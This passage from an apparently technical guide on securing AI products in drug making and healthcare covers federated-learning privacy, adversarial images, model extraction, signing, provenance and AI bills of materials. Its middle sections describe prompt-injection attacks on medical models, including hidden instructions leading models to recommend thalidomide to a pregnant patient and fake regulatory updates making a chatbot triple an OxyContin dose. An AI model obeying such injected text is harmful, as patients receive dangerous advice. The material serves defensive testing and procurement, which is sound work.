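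Revvity Signals lets its own customers join the programme, and its *TuneLab-at-Revvity Federated Learning Program* (2026) describes the data flow. A participant's molecules and test results stay in its Revvity cloud environment, where the software retrains Lilly's models on them. The retrained models are then sent in encrypted form to a "federation partner" chosen by Lilly, which combines them and returns a new global model. According to the document, this makes it "impossible" for other organisations, including Lilly, to know about the training data.

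That claim is too strong. Encryption protects a model in transit to the federation partner, but the partner has to decrypt it before combining it with others, unless it uses something like secure aggregation. The document mentions neither secure aggregation nor differential privacy, and it reports no attack-test results. The returned global model could also reveal some of the data. NVIDIA FLARE includes tools for protecting updates, but a customer cannot assume the operator has switched them on.

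Each TuneLab participant must contribute at least 1,000 test results a year, which could come from as few as 200 molecules. Small training sets leaked most in Krüger and colleagues' experiments, although TuneLab adds the new data to a model that Lilly has already trained on far more. If new firms keep joining between rounds, other participants could compare the models from before and after, much as in Pejo and colleagues' attack. MELLODDY's 90% figure does not directly apply to TuneLab, because it concerned updates from single training steps, whereas TuneLab participants at Revvity send retrained models. A biotech firm could ask Lilly to run a membership attack on the models that the federation partner receives.

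The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network is a consortium of nine drug companies that uses software from Apheris. In its first project, AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda jointly trained OpenFold3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the drug molecules bound to them. They used 20,167 unpublished structures. Apheris reports that the share of drug molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8% on 1,056 structures kept out of training. This gain is much larger than MELLODDY's, so these companies have a stronger reason to accept some risk.

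Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* explains that each company trained inside its own environment and allowed only outbound connections, so no outside system could initiate one. The software combined the companies' updates after every ten training steps. Apheris calls this step "privacy-preserving" but doesn't name the method, so it is unclear whether the coordinator could read each company's update.

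Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* adds that the models are "attack-tested" and that this confirms they do not leak sensitive information. Testing with attacks is the right approach, and TuneLab's document describes no comparable tests. But the Apheris page does not name the attacks or give the false-positive rate or the results. Failed attacks also cannot confirm that a model leaks nothing, since the second attack in Krüger and colleagues' study found molecules that the first missed.

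The published accounts of the three projects compare as follows:

| | MELLODDY | TuneLab through Revvity | AISB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where each company's data stay | Its own cloud account | Its Revvity cloud environment | Its own environment |
| Protection of single updates | Secure aggregation | Encryption in transit | "Privacy-preserving", method not named |
| Differential privacy | Rejected because of accuracy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
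| Attack tests | Published, with results | Not mentioned | Claimed, without results |
| Review of the platform | Outside audit and review by all ten companies | Not mentioned | Security approval by each company |

Access to the finished weights also matters, because an attacker who has them can test as many molecules as they like. Amsen reported in April that AISB's training would improve the public version of OpenFold3, but Apheris now states that the weights belong to the participating members. Keeping the weights private excludes outsiders but not the other members, who are the competitors a drug company worries about most. ORNL, the US government laboratory at Oak Ridge, has helped develop tags that can trace a leaked copy of a jointly trained model to the participant that received it. The tags may discourage a member from passing the model on, but they cannot detect whether a member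 has searched its own copy for a rival's compounds.

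## Attack tests on the running product

Besides looking for leaked training data, an attacker who can only send inputs to a finished product can try adversarial inputs, prompt injection and model extraction. In medical experiments from 2025 and 2026, these attacks often succeeded against undefended models. Many defences lowered the success rate, but none stopped the attacks completely.

### Altered images

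To create an adversarial input, an attacker looks for small pixel changes that raise the model's score for a wrong answer. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tested this on five image datasets with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attack programs, most of which need the model's weights. Each pixel could change by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. Under attack, ordinary models fell to 0% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across classes), while models trained on deliberately altered images kept between 57% and 74%. On pneumonia X-rays, such a model scored 84% without an attack and 74% under attack.

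Adversarial training was much less effective against an attack that alters chest X-rays with an image generator. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), the attack reduced a classifier's AUROC to 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. Smoothing or compressing each image before classification raised it only to about 0.46, and adversarial training raised it to 0.54 at best. Yet clinicians often found that the altered X-rays still showed the same diagnosis. A supplier that describes its model as "adversarially trained" should therefore name the attacks it tested and the size of the changes it allowed them to make.

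Combining defences helps somewhat. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that adversarial training alone cut successful attacks by 58%. Adding input filtering blocked 72% of adversarial images but lowered accuracy on clean ones by about 3%.

Keeping the weights secret does not rule out these attacks, because an attacker can develop altered images on other models and then try them on the target. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% for this approach against one medical model on a set of 100 chest X-rays. The paper counted any wrong class as a success, which is easier to achieve than a particular wrong class.

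For the vial camera, an attacker would have to alter the images between the camera and the computer, or change the vials or the lighting. An input check can reject images with the wrong size or exposure, but it would not detect a change of four brightness levels. The supplier can protect the images better by authenticating the connection, so that the computer accepts images only from the camera.

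### Hidden instructions

A language model receives its instructions and the content it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the two. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. They inserted text promoting an unsuitable treatment, sometimes supported by invented studies. The models gave unsafe recommendations in 102 of 108 conversations with the injected text and in 4 of 108 without it.

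In October 2025, the team tested one scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, then leading models. Simulated malicious code in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the first message. Two of the models recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient in all five runs, and the third did so in four. An attacker with that much control over a browser could change the displayed answer directly, so a poisoned document is probably the more important route of attack.

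Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested that route on 591 medical exam questions. They added one passage arguing for a wrong answer to each patient record, in eight different styles. Several language-model agents then discussed the harder cases and gave a joint answer. The discussion did not reliably protect them, because every agent read the same poisoned record. The table shows how often the system switched from the correct answer to the attacker's, using either of two open models, Qwen or Llama:

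| Defence | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% |
| Warning in the instructions | 18.7% | 61.1% |
| Markers around the record | 27.8% | 62.0% |
| Task repeated after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% |
| Detector that blocks suspicious records | 18.7% | 36.3% |
| Filter that removes injected text | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Model trained to resist injection | Not tested | 54.7% |
| Check against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% |

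Marking where the record begins and ends did not help here, although suppliers often mention that they separate instructions from content. The filter worked better, but it is designed to detect instructions, and an attack doesn't need to contain any. A note that falsely reported a consensus among specialists succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama, even against the best existing defence.

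Sakib and colleagues designed the check in the last row. A small model first separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If a judgement supports the system's answer, a second model checks all the judgements and removes any that the findings do not support. The system then decides again. This costs about $2 per 1,000 records. The check cannot catch a forged laboratory value, because it takes the findings as given. It can also remove correct advice if the second model lacks the knowledge to confirm it. On the hardest questions, a correct note raised accuracy from 37% to 83% without the check, but only to 52% with it.

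Text inside an image can also mislead a model. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models that interpret both text and video on 100 surgical clips. False text in the prompt lowered the best model's accuracy from 80% to 45% and another's from 65% to 21%. When the false text appeared on the video throughout the clip, the best model's accuracy was 50%. If the vial supplier replaced its classifier with a general vision-language model, an attacker could try to inject instructions by printing them on a label.

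### Copying the model

Raj, Swaika and colleagues copied a model that detects gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images (*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, 2025). They sent it 5,000 frames from public ultrasound videos and recorded only the final label for each. They then trained their own networks on the labelled frames and the remaining unlabelled ones. The best copy was right 77% of the time, compared with 90% for the original and about 70% for each of two radiologists. A competitor could use such a copy to start its own product at less expense, and an attacker could practise adversarial inputs on it without the supplier noticing.

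Returning only labels therefore does not prevent copying, although it makes some attacks on training data harder. Raj and colleagues also tried three defences that distort the model's answers to mislead a thief. None consistently made the copies worse, and when a defence did make a copy worse, the original model usually lost accuracy too.

Query limits can slow a thief down, but a limit low enough to stop a 5,000-query attack would also block ordinary customers. A hospital that sends 100 scans a day would reach 5,000 in 50 days. On a filling line that inspects 300 vials a minute, the model classifies 5,000 images in about 17 minutes, and someone at the plant who can record the images and the reject signals does not need to send any queries.

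### Limiting what a misled model can do

If a supplier cannot stop a model from following injected instructions, it can still restrict what the model can do. An assistant that summarises batch records needs permission to read the records of one batch, but not to edit them, open other batches or send e-mail.

A dispute over a medical chatbot shows how much permissions matter. The start-up Doctronic runs a public chatbot and a separate Utah pilot in which AI renews routine prescriptions. In January 2026 the security firm Mindgard, which sells AI testing, attacked the public chatbot with fake regulatory updates. According to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the chatbot then wrote a clinical note that tripled a patient's OxyContin dose. Mindgard says such notes go to a human doctor.

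Doctronic told MedCity News for *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026) that the Utah system works differently. It can only renew existing prescriptions for 190 listed medicines, checks doses against outside databases, and cannot renew controlled substances such as OxyContin. If that is accurate, an attacker could make the Utah chatbot write dangerous text but could not get it to prescribe OxyContin. Mindgard had not tested that version and said it could neither prove nor disprove that the version existed.

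Output filters check a model's output before it reaches a person or another system. They work best where ordinary software can apply a fixed rule, such as a maximum dose. A filter that looks for alarming language would miss a polite recommendation for the wrong drug. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to treat all AI output as untrusted until they have validated it, and to let AI recommend medication changes but not carry them out.

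Logs let investigators find the cause of an incident, but they do not stop an attack. They should include the inputs, the documents retrieved, the outputs and every action the product took. Without the documents, nobody can tell whether an attacker or an ordinary error caused a bad answer. The logs will also contain confidential records, so the supplier has to protect the logs as carefully as the original data.

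Anomaly alerts are most useful against attackers who need many attempts, such as someone who sends thousands of similar queries. A poisoned document that works the first time may look like normal use. Once an alert is confirmed, the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a graduated response: limit the rate of queries, restrict inputs and outputs, remove some of the product's capabilities and, if necessary, shut it down.

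### Scoping a test and reporting it

In a red-team exercise, unlike an ordinary penetration test, the testers play an attacker who wants a particular result. For the batch-record assistant, they might play an outside laboratory that can edit one test certificate, and try to make the assistant leave a failed sterility test out of its summary. The supplier and the testers should agree in advance on the result to attempt, the time available, the attacker's starting access and the systems that are off limits. The safest target is a copy of the live system filled with invented records, because a successful attack on the live system could damage batch data.

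The testers should report the exact model version and its settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two products with the same weights but different safeguards, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and specifies which one each test used. A supplier that builds on such a model adds its own instructions, documents and tools, so the customer needs test results for the finished product as well as those from the model maker.

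The attacker's access matters just as much. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who have the model's weights, those who receive its output scores, and those who receive only its final answers. Testers should also report whether they knew which defences were in place, because real attackers may find out.

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts, and a supplier could truthfully advertise very different rates for the same model. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt at prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

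The definition of success can also change the result. Lee, Jang and Choi (2026), in *MPIB*, rate medical answers for harm from 0 to 4 and regard 3 or higher as severe. They found that a defence can reduce the share of answers rated 2 or higher without reducing the share rated 3 or higher. When Sakib and colleagues used the same scale on their Llama system, their check cut harmful answers by two fifths, from 33.3% to 19.9%, and severely harmful answers by almost four fifths, from 10.0% to 2.1%.

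The testers should also explain who judged the answers. In *MPIB*, the main judge was a language model. Two other models also judged whether a poisoned document had led to severe harm, and their verdicts matched the main judge's in only 75% and 79% of cases. Human experts should check at least a sample.

Finally, after the supplier has made its fixes, the testers should repeat their successful attacks and try variations of them. Only a retest can show that an attack no longer works, because a supplier can close a ticket without fixing the flaw. Mindgard told Axios for *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) that Doctronic's support team had marked Mindgard's report as resolved, then closed the ticket again two days after Mindgard replied that the flaws were still there.

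### What zero successes prove

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts against the batch-record assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate, p, could still be above zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate much above 1% per attempt. That may sound reassuring, but attackers can try more than once. If the rate really is 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is:

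1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

An attacker with 100 tries would then have about a 63% chance of succeeding. To show with the same confidence that this chance is at most 5%, the red team would need about 5,800 attempts without a success.

Small tests can miss weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, a tester who made 300 independent attempts would have a 22% chance of never succeeding.

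Real attempts are rarely independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 different attacks repeated ten times, and the product always gives the same answer to the same input, the testers have effectively made only 30 attempts. The upper bound is then about 9.5% instead of 1%. Dependence can also make repeated attacks less successful than the formula predicts. At 17.8% per attempt, 200 independent attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have included a success, but the measured rate of at least one success was 78.6%. Attacks probably failed every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others, so a customer should ask for results by task.

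Even a correctly calculated bound applies only to attacks like those the red team tried. A real attacker can study the defence, see which attempts come close and improve them. Nasr and colleagues did this systematically against 12 published defences, using programs that proposed attacks, scored the model's responses and used the most promising attempts to produce new ones. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two of the defences, which mark the trusted text or repeat the user's task, let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

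The check that Sakib and colleagues developed resisted attacks better, but some still succeeded. With Qwen, each of their eight fixed attacks succeeded in at most 9.1% of cases. When an attacker could rewrite the text up to five times after reading the system's answers, the success rate rose to between 27% and 35%, compared with 54% to 84% without the check.

More attempts from the same list of known attacks would not close this gap. The customer should ask whether the testers designed attacks against this particular defence and how much time they had. It should also check when the test was done, because attackers keep learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company Gray Swan now repeats its public prompt-injection competition several times a year. The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for successful attacks on AI agents in the form companies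 deploy.

### Who should run the tests

Regulated customers and their advisers disagree about whether robustness testing belongs in the customer's acceptance tests. The Health Sector Coordinating Council expects suppliers to provide security test results that cover adversarial robustness, altered inputs and model inversion. It also wants hospitals to run their own prompt-injection tests before a product goes live. For later updates to low-risk products, it accepts that the supplier's testing may be enough.

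The main arguments for leaving the tests to the supplier are its skill and its access to the model. The supplier has the weights and can pay for one thorough test that benefits all its customers. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 people for their human attack tests, which few hospitals or drug makers could do. A weak test by the customer may give managers false confidence if it finds nothing. Adversarial testing is also hard to fit into computerised system validation, because testers normally set the steps and the pass mark in advance, while a good attacker changes the steps along the way.

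Customers have reason to run their own tests, because the supplier chooses its tests and has a commercial interest in good results. The supplier also cannot test every customer's installation. A hospital may connect a chatbot to its patient records with broader permissions than the supplier intended, and the Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that updates often reset security settings to their defaults. The Doctronic dispute also supports customer testing, since one version was tested and people then argued about another.

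The supplier is better placed to test how easily someone can mislead the model, preferably with outside testers who adapt their attacks, while the customer can better test what a misled model could do at its own site. The customer's test fits into an acceptance protocol. A tester logs in with the assistant's account and tries to edit a batch record, open another batch and send a file outside the company. Each attempt must fail, whatever instructions the model has received. For the vial camera, the tester can try to feed the computer an image from another source and confirm that the line rejects the vial. Neither test requires expertise in machine learning, and the customer can repeat both after every update.

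## Signatures, provenance and component lists

A red-team report or an acceptance test applies to one version of a model. A drug maker can rely on the result only if its filling line runs that version. If the supplier has signed the model, a computer can check this in seconds. Suppliers can also provide machine-readable records of how they trained a model and what the product contains. The customer can confirm who issued these records and that nobody has altered them since, but usually can't confirm that they are true.

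### How model signing works

A digital signature needs two keys. The supplier signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Companies have signed ordinary software this way for decades. A model usually consists of several files, and separate signatures would not show that the files belong together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers them all with one signature. It comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, and works as follows:

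1. A program calculates a hash of every file in the model.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model files stay unchanged.
4. If the supplier uses Sigstore, a free signing service, the program also enters the signing in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
5. Before loading the model, the customer's computer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The model passes only if every file matches.

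*A tool for signing and verifying ML models* explains that a supplier can monitor the public log to find out whether someone else has signed a model in its name. Sigstore's certificates also expire within minutes, so there is no long-lived key to steal. However, the log reveals when a supplier signs a release. To keep this private, a supplier can run its own Sigstore service or use ordinary keys, preferably in a hardware device that never releases them. OpenSSF's signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, supports such devices.

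A valid signature shows only that somebody signed the files. An attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement with a different key, so the customer has to specify whose signature it expects. IBM's instructions for checking its Granite language models include the exact e-mail address that must have signed them. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* has users download the company's certificate from its website, but an attacker who controlled the website could replace the certificate along with the model. A drug maker could avoid this risk by getting the certificate directly from its supplier when they sign the contract.

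### The vial model, from release to filling line

Suppose the supplier releases version 3.2 of the vial model. The release contains the weights and a configuration file, which sets the score at which the line rejects a vial. Someone who raised that score could let cracked vials through without changing the weights, so the signature has to cover both files.

The supplier should sign the model as soon as training ends and again at release. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends this because an insider could alter the model between the two points. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group that includes Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft.)

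The drug maker verifies the signature on arrival, installs the model and runs its acceptance tests. If the model passes, the drug maker records the root hash (a single hash calculated from the whole manifest) in its validation report. From then on, the inspection computer recalculates the root hash each time it loads the model and will not start if the result differs from the recorded one. This would be one way to meet the requirement in draft Annex 22 to detect unauthorised changes.

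The plant needs the recorded hash as well as the signature. If a technician installs version 3.3 before the plant has validated it, or an attacker reinstalls version 3.1, which has a known weakness, the signature check will still pass because the supplier signed both versions. Only a comparison with the approved hash will show that the plant is not running the model it validated.

Installation can complicate the comparison because some software converts a model into a faster form for a particular processor, which changes the file and therefore its hash. CoSAI calls for a new signature after any such conversion. Conversion can also slightly change the model's outputs, so the plant should run its acceptance tests on the converted file and record that file's hash.

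The plant should store the approved hash on another computer and run the comparison from there, which makes it harder for someone who controls the inspection computer to defeat the check.

An ordinary computer can hash a ResNet-50 network, the type in ISPE's inspection project, in about a second, since it occupies about 100 megabytes. NVIDIA's example of a signed language model is 131 gigabytes. For models of that size, CoSAI suggests hashing several files at once or dividing large files into portions.

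A customer of a hosted language model can't verify the model maker's signature itself, because it never receives the model files. It can ask the supplier to verify the signature and keep the results, but it then has to trust the supplier's account.

### Provenance of a training run

A signature does not show how the supplier made the model. A provenance record can, by linking the finished files to the data, code and machine that produced them. A common format is the in-toto statement, which in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines. The statement contains the names and hashes of the files it describes, the type of claim, and the claim itself. SLSA, another OpenSSF project, defines the claim for software builds. Its name stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. SLSA's authors designed it for ordinary programs, but a training run fits the same structure:

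| Part of the record | Entry for the vial model |
|---|---|
| Subject | Version 3.2, with its root hash |
| Inputs | Hash of the image snapshot, version of the training code, hash of the starting weights |
| Settings | Number of passes through the data, random seed |
| Builder | Identity of the training service |
| Run details | Start and finish times |

Provenance records are most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose the supplier discovers in September that an intruder used a labeller's account in March. The supplier can identify the image snapshots that contain the labeller's work, search its provenance records for those snapshots' hashes and tell the affected customers which model versions to withdraw. Without the records, it might have to suspect every model it has trained since March.

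How far a customer can trust a provenance record depends on who wrote it. SLSA's lowest build level requires only that the record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the people who start a build. If an engineer at the vial supplier can enter the snapshot's hash by hand, the customer has only the engineer's word that it is correct.

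Customers can sometimes check the provenance of ordinary software by rebuilding it from source code and comparing hashes. This rarely works for models. Parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so a second training run usually gives slightly different weights even with the same data and code. An auditor could compare the two models' test scores, but similar scores would not rule out a backdoor in one of them.

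Special hardware can provide stronger evidence of how a model was trained. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes several systems that create provenance records during training. One, AICert, uses hardware to bind the training settings, the dataset's hash and the resulting model into a single proof. This makes it harder for a supplier to claim later that it used a different dataset. However, the proof would still be valid if the dataset had been poisoned.

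### Who signs models in 2026

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later versions may not be compatible. According to OpenSSF, Google has worked with its model-sharing site Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically when their developers upload them. Automatic signing would save developers work, but a signature created at upload cannot be used to detect changes made between training and upload.

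These signatures mainly protect integrity. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity: basic integrity, links between a model and its predecessors, and detailed provenance that software can check against a company's rules. When OpenSSF introduced its format in 2025, it still planned to add fields for training data and hardware. Suppliers can already provide provenance in a separate in-toto statement about the same root hash.

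Healthcare buyers have not pushed hard for signatures. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's assessment questions for suppliers cover model versions, rollback and outside components, but not signed models. A hospital that uses the list unchanged could therefore approve a supplier without learning whether it can verify the files that supplier sends.

### The AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials helps a customer check whether a newly discovered problem affects the products it uses. If researchers report a backdoor in a public set of weights, a hospital with 200 AI products can search its bills of materials for those weights instead of writing to every supplier.

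An ordinary software list, such as the one section 524B requires, can leave out the model. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July by the US cybersecurity agency and 17 partner agencies, allows authors to exclude files that are not code. A supplier could argue that a weight file is one. The document refers readers to separate guidance on AI, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had published in May. That guidance groups its recommended fields into seven clusters:

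| Cluster | Examples for the vial product |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool; the author's signature |
| System | Components, data flows, whether the supplier trains on customers' images |
| Models | Version, hash, architecture, starting model, known limitations |
| Datasets | Source, hash, labelling steps, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | Libraries and firmware; link to a hardware list |
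| Security | Controls, certificates, where to find known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | Robustness results, uptime, time to resolve incidents |

The dataset fields include how the supplier collected and labelled its training images, which draft Annex 22 leaves open. The G7 guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) notes that following it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include a software list in their technical documentation. This requirement probably applies to manufacturers of inspection machines, but the Act does not oblige them to publish the list.

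Two formats dominate. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, began as a way to record software licences, while CycloneDX comes from the security community OWASP. Both now have fields for models and datasets, and CISA advises customers to accept any widely used format. A shortened CycloneDX entry for the vial model could look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
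    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "vial-inspector",
      "version": "3.2",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {"type": "machine-learning-model", "name": "ResNet-50"}
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{"ref": "vial-images-2026-03"}]
        }
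      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "vial-images-2026-03",
      "name": "Vial images, snapshot of March 2026",
      "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41d7..."}]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "ancestors" field shows that the supplier started from a ready-made ResNet-50, from which the model could have inherited a backdoor. A real entry should also give the exact source and hash of those starting weights, since many versions of ResNet-50 exist. The customer's software can compare the model's hash with the signed manifest to confirm that the list describes the installed file.

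Publicly available models often lack the information needed for a useful component list. Erfan and colleagues used an OWASP tool to generate lists for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The tool scores each list for completeness, and the average was 54 out of 100. Every list had the basic fields that the format requires, but only 39% named a dataset and 17% described technical limitations. Almost all had a filled-in description field, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) were more than placeholder text.

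Some of these gaps may come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, but developers often include one in their documentation, so the tool probably missed many. The low figure for datasets is more worrying for a supplier that builds on a public model, because the supplier cannot pass on information that the original developer never published. Of the models with a linked research paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of the others. The best lists, including some for versions of the medical language models BioMistral and MedGemma, scored only 68.7.

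A customer should therefore check the individual fields in a list, not only whether the list exists. The Health Sector Coordinating Council asks suppliers for an AI bill of materials "or equivalent documentation". Accepting an equivalent is reasonable for a small supplier, but a customer with hundreds of products can't search a folder of PDF files as easily as a set of bills of materials.

### Weight files that can run code

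Some model files can harm a computer as soon as someone loads them. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding objects in memory. These instructions can call any Python function on the computer, including one that deletes files or downloads other software. An attacker can add such a call to a weight file, and the computer will run it during loading. The model may still work normally afterwards, in which case an acceptance test would not reveal the intrusion. Attackers have placed such files in public repositories.

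Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only data. The file starts with a header that gives the name, size and position of each block of weights, and the rest is the weights. A program that opens the file copies these numbers into memory and finds no code to run. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that Hugging Face has offered the format to the PyTorch Foundation, which could make it more widely available.

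By default, recent versions of PyTorch block calls to functions outside an approved list when loading a pickle file. However, a validated inspection computer may run older software for years, because every update has to go through change control. The simplest rule for a drug maker is to reject all pickle files, which CoSAI gives as an example of a company policy. A supplier that has only a pickle file can convert the weights on an isolated computer and sign the result.

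Safetensors protects the computer, but the weights in the file can still contain a backdoor that affects the model's decisions. The format also does not include the code that turns the weights into a working network, so the supplier has to sign that code too.

### Valid records for a bad model

A signature, like a plain hash, reveals only changes made after signing. If a contract labeller inserts a backdoor before the supplier takes its snapshot, the signature, the provenance record and the component list will all pass the plant's checks.

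CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also claims, less carefully, that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can prove that a faulty model came from the supplier, so it could equally help a customer win a lawsuit.

CoSAI also cites the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, as an example of the danger of leaked signing keys. In that attack, intruders inserted malicious code before the company signed its software, so the updates customers installed had valid signatures. The case illustrates tampering before signing better than it illustrates key theft.

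Suppliers can also sign claims about a model, such as its score on a test set. The signature proves who made the claim but not whether it is correct. The signature still has some value, because a supplier cannot later deny having made a false claim, and the customer can stop trusting that supplier's other records.

CISA notes that an author's signature on a component list likewise does not show that the list is accurate or complete, and suggests that customers use software analysis tools to find unlisted components. These tools can often detect an unlisted library in an installed product, but they can't determine from a model's weights which images the supplier trained it on. Membership inference could test whether particular records that the customer already has were in the training data, within the limits that Krüger and colleagues found. To check the list of datasets, an auditor has to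 compare it with the supplier's own storage and training logs.

### Signatures that have to last for years

EU manufacturing rules require plants to keep batch records until at least five years after certifying the batch or one year after it expires, whichever is later. An investigator might therefore need to find out in 2032 which model inspected a batch in 2026. By then the signing certificate will have expired, and the supplier may have changed its signing software. The plant should archive the model, its manifest and signature, the certificate, any proof from the log and a working copy of the verification program.

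The keys also have to remain secure. The usual minimum key length for RSA, a common signature method, is 2,048 bits, but NIST's key-management guidance allows that length for new signatures only until the end of 2030. A supplier that signs with RSA today should use at least 3,072 bits.

A large quantum computer could calculate an RSA private key from the public one, even if the keys were longer. The elliptic-curve signatures that many signing tools use have the same weakness. Someone with such a machine could forge the supplier's signature on a different model and backdate it to 2026. In 2024, NIST published two standards for signatures designed to resist quantum computers, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. CISA and the G7 group also name an international standard for hash-based signatures, which serves the same purpose. A customer should ask when the supplier will switch to quantum-resistant signatures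 and whether its signing tool can use more than one method, because researchers may later find weaknesses in a new method too.

Old records need less drastic treatment. SHA-256, the usual hash, should remain secure against known quantum attacks. Even if someone could forge the signature, the root hash in the plant's validation report would still identify the right model, provided nobody can alter the report. The plant can also have an independent service timestamp its archive and sign it again with a newer method before the old one becomes unsafe.

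### Suppliers' objections

Suppliers often object to the effort. Signing takes one command, and NVIDIA says in CoSAI's paper that it added the step to its publishing process without difficulty, though NVIDIA helped design the format and has large engineering teams. Provenance and component lists require more work, because a supplier has to keep snapshots, record its settings and issue a new list with each release. CISA concedes that cloud services may change too often for the usual way of doing this to be practical. The objection is weaker for the vial model, because change control already limits that model to a few releases a year. If a model was trained before the supplier kept such records, it is more honest to mark the missing fields as unknown than to reconstruct them from memory.

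Another objection to component lists is that they show attackers which vulnerable library a product contains. This is not very convincing for ordinary software, since attackers can often find the library by examining the product, while customers without a list don't know that they need a patch. The objection is more convincing for models, because an attacker who learns which public weights the supplier started from can use them to prepare adversarial images. The supplier can reduce the risk by giving the list only to customers. CISA allows such access controls as long as authorised customers can still load the data into their security tools.

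Trade secrets are the most serious concern, because the G7 fields include the architecture, training methods and data sources. A supplier can disclose the sensitive fields under a confidentiality agreement, or let an auditor read them at its office without taking copies. CISA also lets authors leave out information if they state whether it is unknown or withheld and offer a way to ask about withheld security details. The customer can then see what is missing and may decide that the list is incomplete.

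A supplier can put the hash of its training snapshot in the component list without showing anyone the images. In a later dispute, an auditor can recalculate the hash to check that the dataset the supplier hands over is the one it listed. For molecules, the supplier should hash the whole snapshot rather than each record. A competitor could hash candidate molecules and look for matches in a list of record hashes, but to match a single hash of the snapshot it would have to reproduce the entire file.

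## Questionnaires, certificates and customer audits

The hash of a training snapshot is of little use to a customer until somebody compares it with the files in the supplier's storage. A drug maker can send an auditor to do this, but it may have hundreds of suppliers and only a few auditors who understand machine learning, so it has to decide how closely to examine each supplier. For most, it relies on questionnaire answers, the supplier's own documents, and certificates or reports from outside auditors.

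### From risk class to approval

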